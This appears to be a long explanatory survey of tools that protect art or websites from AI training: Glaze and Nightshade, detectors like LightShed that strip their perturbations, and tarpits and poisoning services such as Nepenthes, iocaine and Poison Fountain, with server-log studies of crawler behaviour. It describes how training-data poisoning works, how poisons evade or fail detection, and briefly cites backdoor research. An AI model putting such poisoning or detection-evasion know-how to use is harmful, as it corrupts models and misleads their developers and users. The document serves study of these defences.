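Glaze also did badly when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning script, people preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the Glaze paper's results correspond to at most 10% on this scale. They found that their script differed from the Glaze team's mainly in the software library, the model and the settings. Different judges may explain part of the gap, since the Glaze team asked artists and this study used paid online workers. But Hönig and colleagues also ran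 both scripts on the same artist's protected pictures, and the standard script, which artists can't prevent a mimic from using, produced visibly better imitations.

The study relied on online workers because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to help show the limits of tools that protect them. Artists might notice failures that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues reply that most of an artist's customers aren't artists either, so she can still lose work to an imitation that convinces laypeople.

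The 50% benchmark measures whether protection survived, not whether the imitation was good. In many of the cases where all five judges preferred the imitation made from unprotected art, the team found that neither imitation captured the style. Protection also varied greatly between artists, and cleaning was least successful for those whose styles the model imitated poorly to begin with. Some artists may therefore credit Glaze with protection that comes from the model's poor imitation of their style, and the tools give them no way to check.

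### Glaze 2.1 and the second-mover argument

Hönig and colleagues shared their results with the tools' makers before publication. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, designed to resist the methods in the study, and pointed out that such cleaning lowers image quality somewhat. That loss doesn't seem to have helped the artists much, because the judges rated image quality and style separately, with very similar results. In September 2024, *GLEAN* reported promising results from a removal model trained on pictures treated with version 2.1.

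According to Hönig and colleagues, no update can solve the underlying problem, because the artist has to move first. Her perturbation is fixed once she publishes a picture, and anyone who downloads the picture can keep it until a better removal method comes along. She can replace the file with a better-protected copy, but the old one may survive in a web archive or on a mimic's disk. Her protection would therefore have to withstand every removal method that anyone might invent. Version 2.1 did not strengthen the protection on pictures that artists had already posted with earlier versions.

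By itself, this argument shows only that protection expires. A commercial illustrator might be glad of two years in which copying her style takes extra effort, and the Glaze team has always presented the program as a stopgap. Hönig and colleagues answer that there was never a safe period, because their best methods used techniques older than the protections. But mimics may not have known that these techniques worked on Glaze, or may not have bothered to use them, and the study doesn't measure what they did. The researchers also warn that a weak tool may encourage artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. That seems possible, but testing it would require a study of artists' behaviour.

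The timing is slightly more favourable for Nightshade. A developer benefits from moving second only if a good detector exists before training starts. Artists could use Nightshade from January 2024, and the first detector with near-perfect published results appeared in August 2025. A model trained between those dates may have learned from treated pictures that its developer could now filter out. Retraining it would be the kind of expense that Nightshade's makers hoped to impose.

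### A detector trained on the tools' own output

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) developed that detector in *LightShed*. They relied on the protection tools being freely available, which lets anyone produce large numbers of treated pictures and learn what the perturbations have in common.

LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then builds an output from the compressed version. This autoencoder learns to output only the perturbation instead of reproducing the picture, so its output for an untreated picture should be almost blank. LightShed measures how varied the output is, using Shannon entropy, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It can then subtract the estimated perturbation δ̂ from the treated picture x to get the cleaned picture, x − δ̂.

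Foerster and colleagues report that their detector, LightShed, caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and never flagged a clean one. At that rate, it would miss one poisoned picture in 5,000, whereas the loss filter in the Nightshade paper missed more than half. An attack that needs 100 poisoned pictures to corrupt a concept would therefore need about 500,000 to get 100 past LightShed. This estimate assumes that the pictures resemble those in the test and come from versions of Nightshade that LightShed's developers have been able to study.

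False alarms shouldn't worry a developer much. The test found none, and even if the detector flagged one clean picture in 10,000, a developer with a billion pictures would lose only 100,000 of them. The computing required is a more reasonable objection, and Shan and colleagues note that any filter must process millions or billions of pictures. But many developers already run a captioning model over their whole collection. Also running an autoencoder probably wouldn't be a serious obstacle for them, though it might be for a hobbyist compiling a large dataset.

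The team also reports that LightShed works against Glaze and that a single model can recognise the perturbations of several tools. They share the code only with researchers who request it, according to the LightShed project page. This restriction probably does little to hold back a large developer, which could build a similar detector from the published description. On the project page, team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi calls the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with the artistic community. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creative workers need to know they are still at risk.

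### Why the perturbations are recognisable

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) compared clean pictures with versions treated by Glaze, Nightshade or both. They found that the perturbations, which people can hardly see, follow the picture's edges, curves and shading rather than looking like random noise.

The same pattern shows up when a picture is broken down into frequencies. Broad areas of light and shade are low frequencies, and fine texture is high. Glaze and Nightshade add most of their energy along directions that are already prominent in the picture, whereas random noise would spread fairly evenly in all directions. This probably helps to hide the changes from people, but it also makes them predictable, and a network trained on enough examples can learn to pick them out. The study is small, and its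 tests of LightShed's internal workings used nine pictures in four versions each.

In the team's tests, LightShed detected 93.8% of the samples based on Nightshade, 50% of those based on Glaze, and all of those based on the two combined. The later version of *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, by Martin, Chan and Ma, describes more clearly how the samples were made. The team laid the tools' noise over a clean picture through masks of various shapes and strengths, which apparently gave 48 samples for each kind of noise. The rates therefore measure how well LightShed recognises partial and often faint traces, not whole protected pictures. They don't contradict the 99.98% for Nightshade, but they suggest that Glaze leaves a weaker trace.

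Some artists, such as the illustrator Zakuga, run their work through Nightshade and then Glaze. Using both seems to make a picture easier to detect. That may be fine for an artist who wants to keep her work out of training, but it makes the picture less useful as poison.

LightShed never detected one coarse kind of random noise, presumably because its training data contained nothing like it. A new protection tool might also escape detection until somebody trained a detector on its output. AI developers could do that with any tool that artists can download, and a secret tool could protect only a few people. Martin and colleagues also tried a perturbation that varied more from picture to picture and adapted to the texture of each area. LightShed still detected it, at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade. They built this perturbation only to probe the detector and never tested whether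 it would protect a picture or poison a model, so the rate can't be used to judge how much protection an artist would lose by making a perturbation harder to detect.

### Training that resists the perturbation

A developer might not need to find the treated pictures. Glaze and Nightshade lose their effect if small changes to the pixels hardly alter the features that a model computes. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tested a feature extractor hardened against such changes. When an image generator was fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, Nightshade's success rate stayed low across the tested shares of Nightshade samples and strengths of perturbation. The hardened extractor also allowed accurate reconstruction of pictures treated with Glaze and Mist. A protester could try to compute new perturbations against it, but would need access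 to it or a similar one.

In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) changed the training procedure instead. Textual inversion is a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one new word for whatever a few pictures show, without changing the rest of the model. Like other training for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, it adds random noise to a picture's features and has the model predict that noise. Some training steps add a little noise, and others add so much that the picture almost disappears.

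The team measured the model's error on 1,000 pictures before and after poisoning. The poison increased the error at low and middle noise levels but not at high ones, evidently because heavy noise masks the perturbation. They therefore trained only at the higher noise levels. They also compressed the pictures first and limited training to the part of each picture that showed the object of interest. This worked about as well as training on clean pictures, for all six poisoning methods they tried.

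This approach suits teaching a model to depict a particular toy or pet. It may be less useful for imitating an artist, because heavy noise also hides brushwork and other fine detail. Confining learning to one object also makes little sense when the style covers the whole canvas.

### Newer image models and stronger perturbations

Better image generators have made protections easier to remove. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried to clean protected pictures using general image-editing models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction. They didn't need to know how each protection worked. Their eight case studies covered six schemes, including Mist, watermarks and a tool against face manipulation, and the more advanced models were generally better at removing protection. They didn't test Glaze or Nightshade,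 so the results for Mist are the closest guide.

In one test, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Mist-protected pictures by Van Gogh and used CLIP to judge the style of the resulting imitations. Without any cleaning, Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three guesses for 1.3% of the imitations. The figure rose to 48.2% after cleaning with a specialised removal method and to 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX, an ordinary image model. But even with FLUX, Van Gogh was CLIP's first guess for only 4.1% of the imitations. The comparison includes no figure for unprotected originals, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage FLUX repaired.

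In another test, the team trained a model on protected pictures of cats and asked people to judge the cats it generated. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had cleaned the pictures first, people found the results a better fit than those from never-protected pictures in more than 80% of comparisons. GPT-4o had apparently improved the pictures as it redrew them. That is ideal for generating a convincing cat, but redrawing could smooth away the artist's particular way of drawing one, which a mimic needs.

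The cat experiment also raises doubts about how widely LightShed works. Pleimling and colleagues tested a version that LightShed's makers had trained for Mist. They conclude that it fails to remove Mist, because participants preferred the results from clean pictures to those from LightShed's output in over 85% of comparisons. But participants did not rate the results from Mist pictures that LightShed hadn't processed significantly worse than those from clean ones, so LightShed may have done some of the damage itself. The study had only 15 participants and can't settle this, but it suggests that subtracting an estimated perturbation is less reliable than detecting one.

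Pleimling and colleagues tried to make the perturbations from two of the schemes survive cleaning by including the cleaning model in the process that computes them. For the tool against face manipulation, only 17% of the pictures kept their protection. For the other scheme, which marks pictures so that their owner can trace unauthorised use, cleaning still removed the mark. The team tried only one general strategy, and neither experiment involved artistic style. They see some promise in placing perturbations in a picture's low frequencies, as one watermark does, because cleaning mostly affects fine detail. But trimming less than 1% of the picture destroyed that watermark.

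### Dropping a picture or cleaning it

Shan's reply is that artists also win if companies detect and discard their treated pictures. Shan and colleagues make the same point in the Nightshade paper, where they call the program a "do-not-train" filter. Unlike robots.txt, it doesn't depend on goodwill, because even a company that cares nothing for an artist's wishes has a reason to avoid a picture that could damage its model.

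The reply assumes that the developer would rather drop the picture than clean it. A company with billions of pictures probably would, as long as few of them are treated. It gains almost nothing from one more illustration, and imperfect cleaning could leave some of the poison in place or spoil the picture. Foerster and colleagues' results fit this reasoning quite well. LightShed's near-perfect score is for detection, and the later test of its cleaning went badly, though on a different tool.

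Developers have more reason to clean treated pictures that are hard to replace. A company that wants the latest digital illustration might find that many of the best artists use Nightshade, which would give it a reason to invest in cleaning. Someone who fine-tunes on one artist's work has no substitute for her pictures and will always try to clean them. A hardened feature extractor would be even worse for the artist, because the developer could train on her pictures safely without knowing which ones she had treated.

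A developer that drops every treated picture may still train on the artist's work, because the filter doesn't remove untreated copies, such as one she posted three years ago or one on a client's website. If a company can cheaply discard the few treated pictures with a detector, the rest of the unlicensed data costs about as much as before, so the company has little added reason to buy licences.

Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, so these companies have had more than two years to prepare. None appears to have published figures on how many treated pictures it finds, or said whether it drops them, cleans them or trains on them unchanged.

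## The design of tarpits, decoy pages and poisoning services

An illustrator who uses Nightshade has to hide the poison inside a picture she wants people to see. Site owners have more freedom, because a web server can send different pages to different visitors. Nepenthes, iocaine, AI Labyrinth and Poison Fountain all give crawlers material that human readers normally never see. These tools differ in how crawlers find the material and in whether it is meant to harm models trained on it.

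### Nepenthes

Nepenthes generates pages under one section of a site. A crawler that follows the owner's link to that section receives a page of links, each leading to another Nepenthes page. Aaron B told 404 Media that the typical crawler "doesn't appear to have a lot of logic" and that it downloads a page, finds the links on it and downloads those too. Nepenthes generates each page when a crawler requests it, so the pages never run out and the owner doesn't have to store them.

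Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly such a maze grows by running their own crawler on a local copy of iocaine and on an ordinary site they built with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In iocaine, each request turned up an average of 4.37 new addresses, and when the team stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. A crawler leaves a maze like this only when it reaches a limit its operator has set, such as a maximum number of pages per site.

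Setting such a limit isn't difficult. When Nepenthes came out, someone on Hacker News who claimed to run an AI company said that such tarpits were easy to avoid. Aaron B disputed this, even for Google, citing several million lines of access logs. Both could be right, because a crawler that gives up after 10,000 pages avoids being trapped forever but still leaves 10,000 lines in the log.

Nepenthes also sends its pages very slowly. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), a site owner's account of installing the program, describes it as "a reverse Slowloris". Slowloris attacks tie up a web server by opening many connections and sending requests very slowly, whereas Nepenthes has the server send its responses slowly to the crawler. If a page takes 30 seconds to arrive instead of a tenth of a second, one connection can fetch 2,880 pages a day instead of 864,000.

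The delay uses very little of the crawler operator's computing power, and a large operator has plenty of other connections. Aaron B accepts that these crawlers are "massively scaled", but argues that they still waste resources on every page. The delay also protects the host by reducing the number of pages it has to generate. But it limits how much rubbish a crawler can collect, which makes the tarpit less effective for the "offensive" use of filling the operator's disks. Aaron B recommends that use to people with "horsepower and bandwidth to burn", and he warns on his site that the code is deliberately malicious. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), an account of an experiment in attracting bots, classes Nepenthes as a "Traditional Slow Tarpit".

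### How a Markov chain writes nonsense

A maze needs only links, but the owner of a Nepenthes site can also fill the pages with text from a Markov chain. In its simplest form, a Markov chain is a table of how often each word follows another in a source text. The program picks a starting word, then repeatedly draws the next word at random according to those frequencies, based only on the current word.

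Suppose the source consists of three sentences: "The cook fills the kettle. The kettle heats the water. The water fills the sink." They give this table:

| Current word | What can come next |
|---|---|
| the | kettle (2 in 6), water (2 in 6), cook (1 in 6), sink (1 in 6) |
| cook | fills |
| fills | the |
| kettle | heats (1 in 2), full stop (1 in 2) |
| heats | the |
| water | fills (1 in 2), full stop (1 in 2) |
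| sink | full stop |

Starting from "the", the chain is as likely to write the invented sentence "The kettle heats the sink." as the source sentence "The kettle heats the water." The probability of the invented sentence is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/6 × 1, and that of the source sentence is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/2. Both equal 1/36. The chain can also produce "The cook fills the kettle heats the water fills the sink.", which is nonsense even though every pair of neighbouring words in it comes from the source.

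A chain can choose the next word based on the last two words instead of one. It could not write "heats the sink", because only "water" follows "heats the" in the source. It could still write "The kettle heats the water fills the sink." Using more preceding words makes the text more fluent, but the chain also copies longer passages from the source.

In practice the source text is usually much longer. *Nepenthes tarpit* describes using Homer's *Iliad* and suggests that every site owner choose a different text so that the output varies. One page from the public Nepenthes maze contains the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". A person notices within a sentence or two that the text is nonsense, but simple statistics may not reveal it. On a standard measure of vocabulary diversity, Zhang and colleagues scored two sets of Nepenthes pages at 135 and 187, against 91 for real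 web text. The generated pages score higher because the chain rarely repeats a word, while a real article keeps returning to its subject. However, training-data filters check much more than vocabulary.

### Iocaine and its marked links

Gergely Nagy, the programmer who wrote iocaine, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he began by sending the script of *Bee Movie* to any crawler whose name he recognised. This worked until more crawlers started hiding their identity. He wanted something that could examine each request more carefully and run fast enough on a cheap rented server with two shared processor cores.

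Many sites have a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request and passes it to the server holding the real pages. Iocaine works with this proxy and checks each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. If the visitor appears to be human, Iocaine signals the proxy to serve the real page. If the visitor appears to be a crawler, Iocaine returns generated text and links.

*iocaine 2.0.0*, the documentation for an earlier version of iocaine, contrasts the program with Nepenthes, which catches only crawlers that follow a link into it. Iocaine serves garbage to a suspected crawler at the first address it requests, even if a real article is there. It also doesn't try to slow crawlers down, though the site owner can configure the proxy to do so.

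Nagy says a few simple checks catch 99% of the bots. One compares the visitor's stated name with a public list of AI crawlers. Another looks for visitors that claim to be Chrome or Firefox but don't send a piece of information that those browsers normally include. Neither check catches a crawler that controls a real browser.

To detect crawlers that use genuine browsers and new network addresses, iocaine puts a distinctive string of characters into every link in the maze. The string appears nowhere on the real site, so a visitor who requests an address containing it must have got the address from the maze, directly or through another crawler. Nagy reasons that running real browsers is expensive, so operators also use simpler programs to collect addresses. If those programs collect marked links, iocaine can recognize the browsers that later request them. A crawler operator who noticed the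 string could skip every link that contains it, but this would work only on sites that use the same string.

Nagy serves garbage instead of an error message partly because crawlers are less likely to follow the marked links from an error page. He also does it because some crawlers reacted to errors by disguising themselves better and returning in larger numbers. This is one person's observation of his own server, though Cloudflare gives much the same reason for not simply blocking bots. But Nagy says that crawlers which identify themselves as belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic usually don't come back in disguise, so an owner worried only about them could probably just block them.

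The text iocaine serves to crawlers depends heavily on its configuration. Nagy's demonstration site runs a Markov chain on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Brave New World*, Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the *Bee Movie* script and a short Hungarian poem. It produces phrases such as "guard would suddenly appear from round the table". By default, the chain uses iocaine's own source code and part of its documentation, and Nagy admits the output looks like garbage. The copy that Zhang and colleagues ran produced pages with titles, metadata, strings of words and links but no article text. Results for that copy may not apply to sites like Nagy's.

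### What iocaine costs its host

*iocaine 3.5.1*, documentation for a more recent version, says that generating a page takes about as many resources as serving a stored file. During the interview, Nagy's server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots, and iocaine was using only roughly a quarter of one processor core.

But serving garbage still took too many resources during a crawler attack that lasted about five hours. Bots looking for images sent some 4,000 requests a second, several times what the server could handle. At one point 20,000 connections were waiting, and Nagy's sites were offline for a few hours. He recovered by falling back on blocking, with the proxy cutting off anyone who requested a marked address instead of sending them garbage.

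All those bots were requesting addresses that iocaine had invented. The maze had therefore helped direct the flood of requests, though nobody can tell whether the bots would otherwise have hit the real pages just as hard. Nagy could always use the block, which takes fewer computing resources, but prefers to collect statistics on how the bots behave.

He has also tried to make crawling more expensive by crashing the crawlers' browsers. When visitors requested marked addresses, he sent them a script that freezes Chrome-based browsers, and he hoped it might also use up the computer's memory. But he says some crawlers use real browsers on computers infected with viruses or other malware, so the frozen computer may belong to someone who does not know it is crawling.

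Nagy believes the garbage also damages models. When he was serving about 30 million garbage pages a day, with a record of 70 million, he said 200 bad pages among a million could ruin a model. He appears to have been thinking of research by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute, but that research doesn't support his claim. The researchers used as few as 250 documents to plant a backdoor, not to make a model generally useless, and random Markov text doesn't teach a model any trigger.

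### AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare generates the pages of AI Labyrinth in advance. An openly available language model first produces a wide range of topics and then writes pages on each. Cloudflare found that generating the topics first made the pages more varied and convincing. It removes anything that could act as malicious code and stores the pages so that it can deliver them quickly. Its customers don't have to generate or host anything.

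When a visitor to a customer's site looks like an unauthorised crawler, Cloudflare inserts links to these pages in the HTML it sends, styled to be invisible in a browser. It does not add the links for ordinary visitors or crawlers it has verified, so a person would enter the maze only if Cloudflare mistook them for a crawler and they then found an invisible link.

Cloudflare feeds records of visits to the maze into the models it uses to recognise crawlers elsewhere. Its founders used a similar method in Project Honeypot, which they started in 2004 to let site owners set traps and pool the addresses of the bots they caught. Many bots now check for hidden links, so Cloudflare builds networks of linked pages that look more like a real site, although it admitted at launch that the pages wouldn't match the structure of every website.

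Cloudflare claimed in its launch announcement that the maze makes it harder for crawlers to collect enough useful data to train models effectively. Any such harm would come from the useful data crawlers miss, because the decoy pages are based on real science. A language model writes the pages, so they probably contain some errors, but these are unintentional.

In August 2026, Cloudflare's documentation described AI Labyrinth as a feature that customers can turn on with a single switch. Its hidden links carry a "nofollow" tag, an instruction to crawlers not to follow them, so crawlers that obey it stay out. Cloudflare records details of the crawlers that follow the links anyway and uses those details to protect every customer who has chosen to block AI bots. A site with little traffic can therefore benefit from a trap on a busy site, while someone running Nepenthes or iocaine alone learns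 only from their own visitors.

### Poison Fountain

The makers of Poison Fountain want to damage models. Futurism reported that a person involved in the project called it a "weapon" in an interview with The Register and argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

The project runs a server that generates new text or code for every request. Participating site owners set up their servers to recognise likely crawlers and forward the crawlers' requests to the project's server. The crawler receives the faulty material from the participating site's address, so it may have no sign that the material came from elsewhere. Futurism quotes the project's promise of a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data".

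Because the generator is in one place, its developer can improve the poison for every participating site at once. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 new versions between February and June 2026, which all took effect without any work by the site owners. The protest therefore also depends heavily on one developer, who wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the project's Reddit community. If the server closed, most participating sites would soon have nothing new to pass on.

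Site owners must also trust material they haven't seen, as *Discourse Poison Fountain*, the page for the forum plugin, warns. By default the plugin accepts only text and sends it to crawlers as plain text, so that a browser won't run any code in it. It adds hidden links only to pages served to visitors who aren't logged in. It also keeps a limited stock of poisoned pages and replaces them at least once a day. A crawler that follows hundreds of hidden links in one visit will probably collect the same pages repeatedly, and a duplicate filter would remove the extra copies.

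*miasma 0.1.14* documents another relay, Miasma, which combines the poison with a maze. It puts the faulty material on a web page with several links that lead back to the relay. To protect the host, Miasma limits how many requests it handles at once and turns away the rest. Zhang and colleagues also describe Slopinator, a program that packages the poisoned code into software repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Some code datasets are built from repository files rather than web pages, so code that appears only on websites could never enter them.

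### The mistakes in Poison Fountain's text and code

Most of Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, and some resembles news reports. Its code documents have a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in a large collection of public code. Three members of Zhang's team checked 322 documents by hand to see whether the code contained the promised mistakes.

They found at least one defect in 68%. In one Swift program, two branches are swapped, so it writes an empty value when there is data to save and tries to save data when there is none. A news report describes a delayed baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Some documentation refers to version 3.20 of the programming language Python, which doesn't exist either. Faulty logic was the most common problem, found in 56.7% of the code documents and 62.7% of the text documents. More than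 half the code documents also misused a real programming interface, a set of commands that one piece of software offers to another.

The team found no defect in the remaining 32%. Some may contain mistakes too subtle to notice, but others are probably ordinary text and code that would not harm a model. Counting every page a crawler takes from Poison Fountain as poison would therefore overstate the amount of harmful data it collects.

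The defects would be hard to find automatically. Each defect the team confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents it collected, so searching for known false names would not uncover other poisoned pages. The phrases that recurred were real, such as standard licence wording. The team also asked six language models to look for the defects. The best model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Stronger models available by late 2026 might do better, but using one to read a whole corpus would be very expensive.

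An AI company could also collect thousands of samples from Poison Fountain, whose server answers any request, and train a detector on them, much as LightShed was trained on treated pictures. It would need to keep collecting because the generator changes so often.

### Costs, detection and search engines

| Tool | Who bears the cost | What the text looks like | How a crawler's operator could recognise it | Main risk to the host's search ranking |
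|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | The crawler loses time; the host generates pages slowly | Links, with optional Markov text | Slow pages, endless addresses, incoherent text | Search crawlers may enter the maze |
| Iocaine | The crawler fetches and stores rubbish; the host handles every request at full speed | Markov text or strings of words, with links | Incoherent text and marked links | A misidentified search crawler gets rubbish at real addresses |
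| AI Labyrinth | The crawler loses time; Cloudflare generates and stores the pages | Fluent and broadly accurate, but irrelevant | Hidden links, tags and unrelated topics | Low if Cloudflare identifies search crawlers correctly |
| Poison Fountain | The developer may train on bad data; the project generates the text and the host relays it | Fluent documentation, news and code, often with errors | Samples from the public server; lists of known relays | Depends on how each site selects crawlers and labels links |

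United Nations University warns in an overview of crawler defences that tarpits may trap search engines and make a site harder to find. Aaron B's boast that even Google had failed to avoid his maze, Nepenthes, supports this warning. If Nepenthes surrounds a site's real pages with thousands of false ones, a search engine may have as much trouble finding the real pages as an AI crawler does.

An owner can reduce the risk by using robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out of the maze, as the Discourse plugin does by default for its poisoned pages. *Nepenthes tarpit*'s author told crawlers to stay away from everything. That is a clear warning, but doing this for a whole public site would also keep out the search engines that bring readers. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes maze excludes only its download folders. Poison Fountain's own server gives no warning, since it answers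 even a request for robots.txt with generated material.

The worst outcome with iocaine is that a search engine receives nonsense instead of the owner's home page. Excluding a separate maze in robots.txt wouldn't prevent this, because iocaine can return garbage at any address on the site. The owner has to make sure the program recognises every search crawler they want to admit.

Cloudflare has taken the most care over search engines. It hides AI Labyrinth's links from verified crawlers and labels the generated pages so that search engines won't index them. The company says the tool doesn't affect a site's search ranking. Any crawler can read these labels, so its operator could use them to avoid the decoys. This would suit a site owner who wants crawlers to obey instructions, as long as the crawler also obeyed the instructions that protect the real pages.

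## Server records of how crawlers behave in traps

A crawler's operator could escape most of these traps by limiting how many pages the crawler takes from one site. Server logs show how many pages large crawlers request in practice. A log records only requests, so it can't show whether any model trained on the pages.

### A billion requests to an invented company

The largest published record comes from Dan Silvers, who presented it in July 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet technical standards. Silvers built a website for a fictional company, ACPWB, and tried to make it look authentic. The site has a lot of text and a simple structure that is easy to crawl. He published a valid robots.txt file and did nothing to slow or block AI bots.

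Most of the requests went to an "archive" with tens of billions of possible addresses. When a crawler requests one, the server uses parts of the address to seed a random-number generator, which selects from lists of ready-made content. The same address always produces the same page, so a crawler that returned would find what looks like an ordinary stored document.

In five months the site served one billion requests for 969 million different addresses, so crawlers rarely fetched the same page twice. Traffic averaged nearly 80 requests a second and peaked at about 1,500.

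| Crawler | Total requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot (search marketing) | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
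| Googlebot Mobile | 5.5 million | 1 |

Silvers says that the top five bots made more than 75% of the requests, but the top five in his table made only about 60%. The two figures may cover different periods or group the bots differently.

The names are also less certain than the table suggests. The traffic that Silvers attributes to Alibaba arrived in bursts exactly on the hour, was labelled as Chrome, and falsely listed Google as the referring site. At one point it overwhelmed his server. Alibaba rents servers to other companies, so some of these requests may have had nothing to do with its Qwen models. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) warns that scrapers often give false names and that some companies disclose nothing about theirs.

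GPTBot made 150 million page requests and requested robots.txt only five times, but it may share a copy of the file with OpenAI's search crawler, which requested it 194,888 times. The low count therefore isn't evidence that GPTBot ignored the file. Meta's crawlers show the same pattern. Silvers also wanted crawlers to come, so his experiment can't show that they disobeyed.

Silvers's server records show that several of the largest crawlers will fetch tens of millions of worthless pages from one site. He suspects that many bots treat each subdomain, such as archives-1991.acpwb.com, as a separate website with its own traffic limit. Sixteen of his archive subdomains each received between 9 and 10.5 million requests. These similar counts fit his theory, but they would also occur if the site linked to every archive equally often.

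Silvers served a billion requests in five months, which is a very large number for one site but equals only about half an hour of the AI crawler traffic that Cloudflare reported in March 2025.

### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

A site's logs can show crawlers disobeying only if the site forbids crawling, so Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two small sites that did. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Common Crawl's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched the file but crawled the pages anyway.

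The ninth was ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when they are needed to answer a ChatGPT user's question. It visited once without reading the file, but read and obeyed it when the team asked ChatGPT to open the site. The team also tested 23 crawlers run by other companies for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one fetched the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied far more traffic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, which covers 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university over 40 days. On one busy site, support staff replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original version barred almost nothing. The second added a request that bots wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one section, and the last barred most bots from the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines,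 were exempt from the restrictions in the last two versions.

The team scored each bot from 0 to 1. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the restricted section, the score is the share of requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt. Under the total ban, a bot may fetch only robots.txt, so the score is the share of its requests that went to that file.

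| Crawler | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Average across all bots | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages support this, but the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data fully obeyed the strictest rule, a total ban. The scores for the delay rule overstate compliance, because many bots already left long gaps between requests and a bot that requested only one page counted as having waited. GPTBot slowed down significantly under that rule, while ClaudeBot and Amazonbot showed no significant change.

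Applebot's score of 0.04 seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that it obeyed robots.txt. But according to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The two strictest files in the test that produced the score named Googlebot and let it in, so Applebot may have been following that policy.

During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. Some may have relied on an old copy, since fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. Bots posing as other crawlers probably account for few of the violations. Only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name came from networks that Google doesn't normally use, although the university's filters may have blocked others.

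ChatGPT-User's perfect compliance score under the total ban is out of date. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports new data showing that the bot reaches sites that have disallowed it. According to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply to this bot because a user starts the request, an exception that matters mainly for retrieval.

These results are a problem for protesters who want to poison the data of AI companies that disobey robots.txt. If the file disallows the poisoned pages, as the Discourse plugin does by default, GPTBot and ClaudeBot will probably stay away. Bytespider would collect them, and so would many visitors that don't identify themselves. Browsers running without a window, a common disguise for scrapers, scored 0.01 under the total ban. The protester can't tell which company, if any, is responsible for these unidentified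 visits.

### Logs from Nepenthes and iocaine

Operators of real traps have published much less than Silvers, mostly as remarks in online discussions. One of the most useful discussions is a 2025 thread started by Ryabitsev-Prime, who administers the Linux kernel project's servers. A participant wrote that his copy of Nepenthes had served over a million pages that month. He said the only way in was a link on a personal page with almost no visitors, and that robots.txt barred crawlers from the maze. If his account is right, some crawlers disobeyed robots.txt on a large scale, but he didn't identify them.

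Nagy, iocaine's author, wrote in the same thread that rate-limiting known bots and serving them a fixed page had only made them return in disguise. When he gave them an endless maze, his real server received 4 to 5 million fewer requests a day, about 99% of his traffic. The disguised visitors had also practically disappeared for two months, and he wrote that the garbage "seems to have satisfied them".

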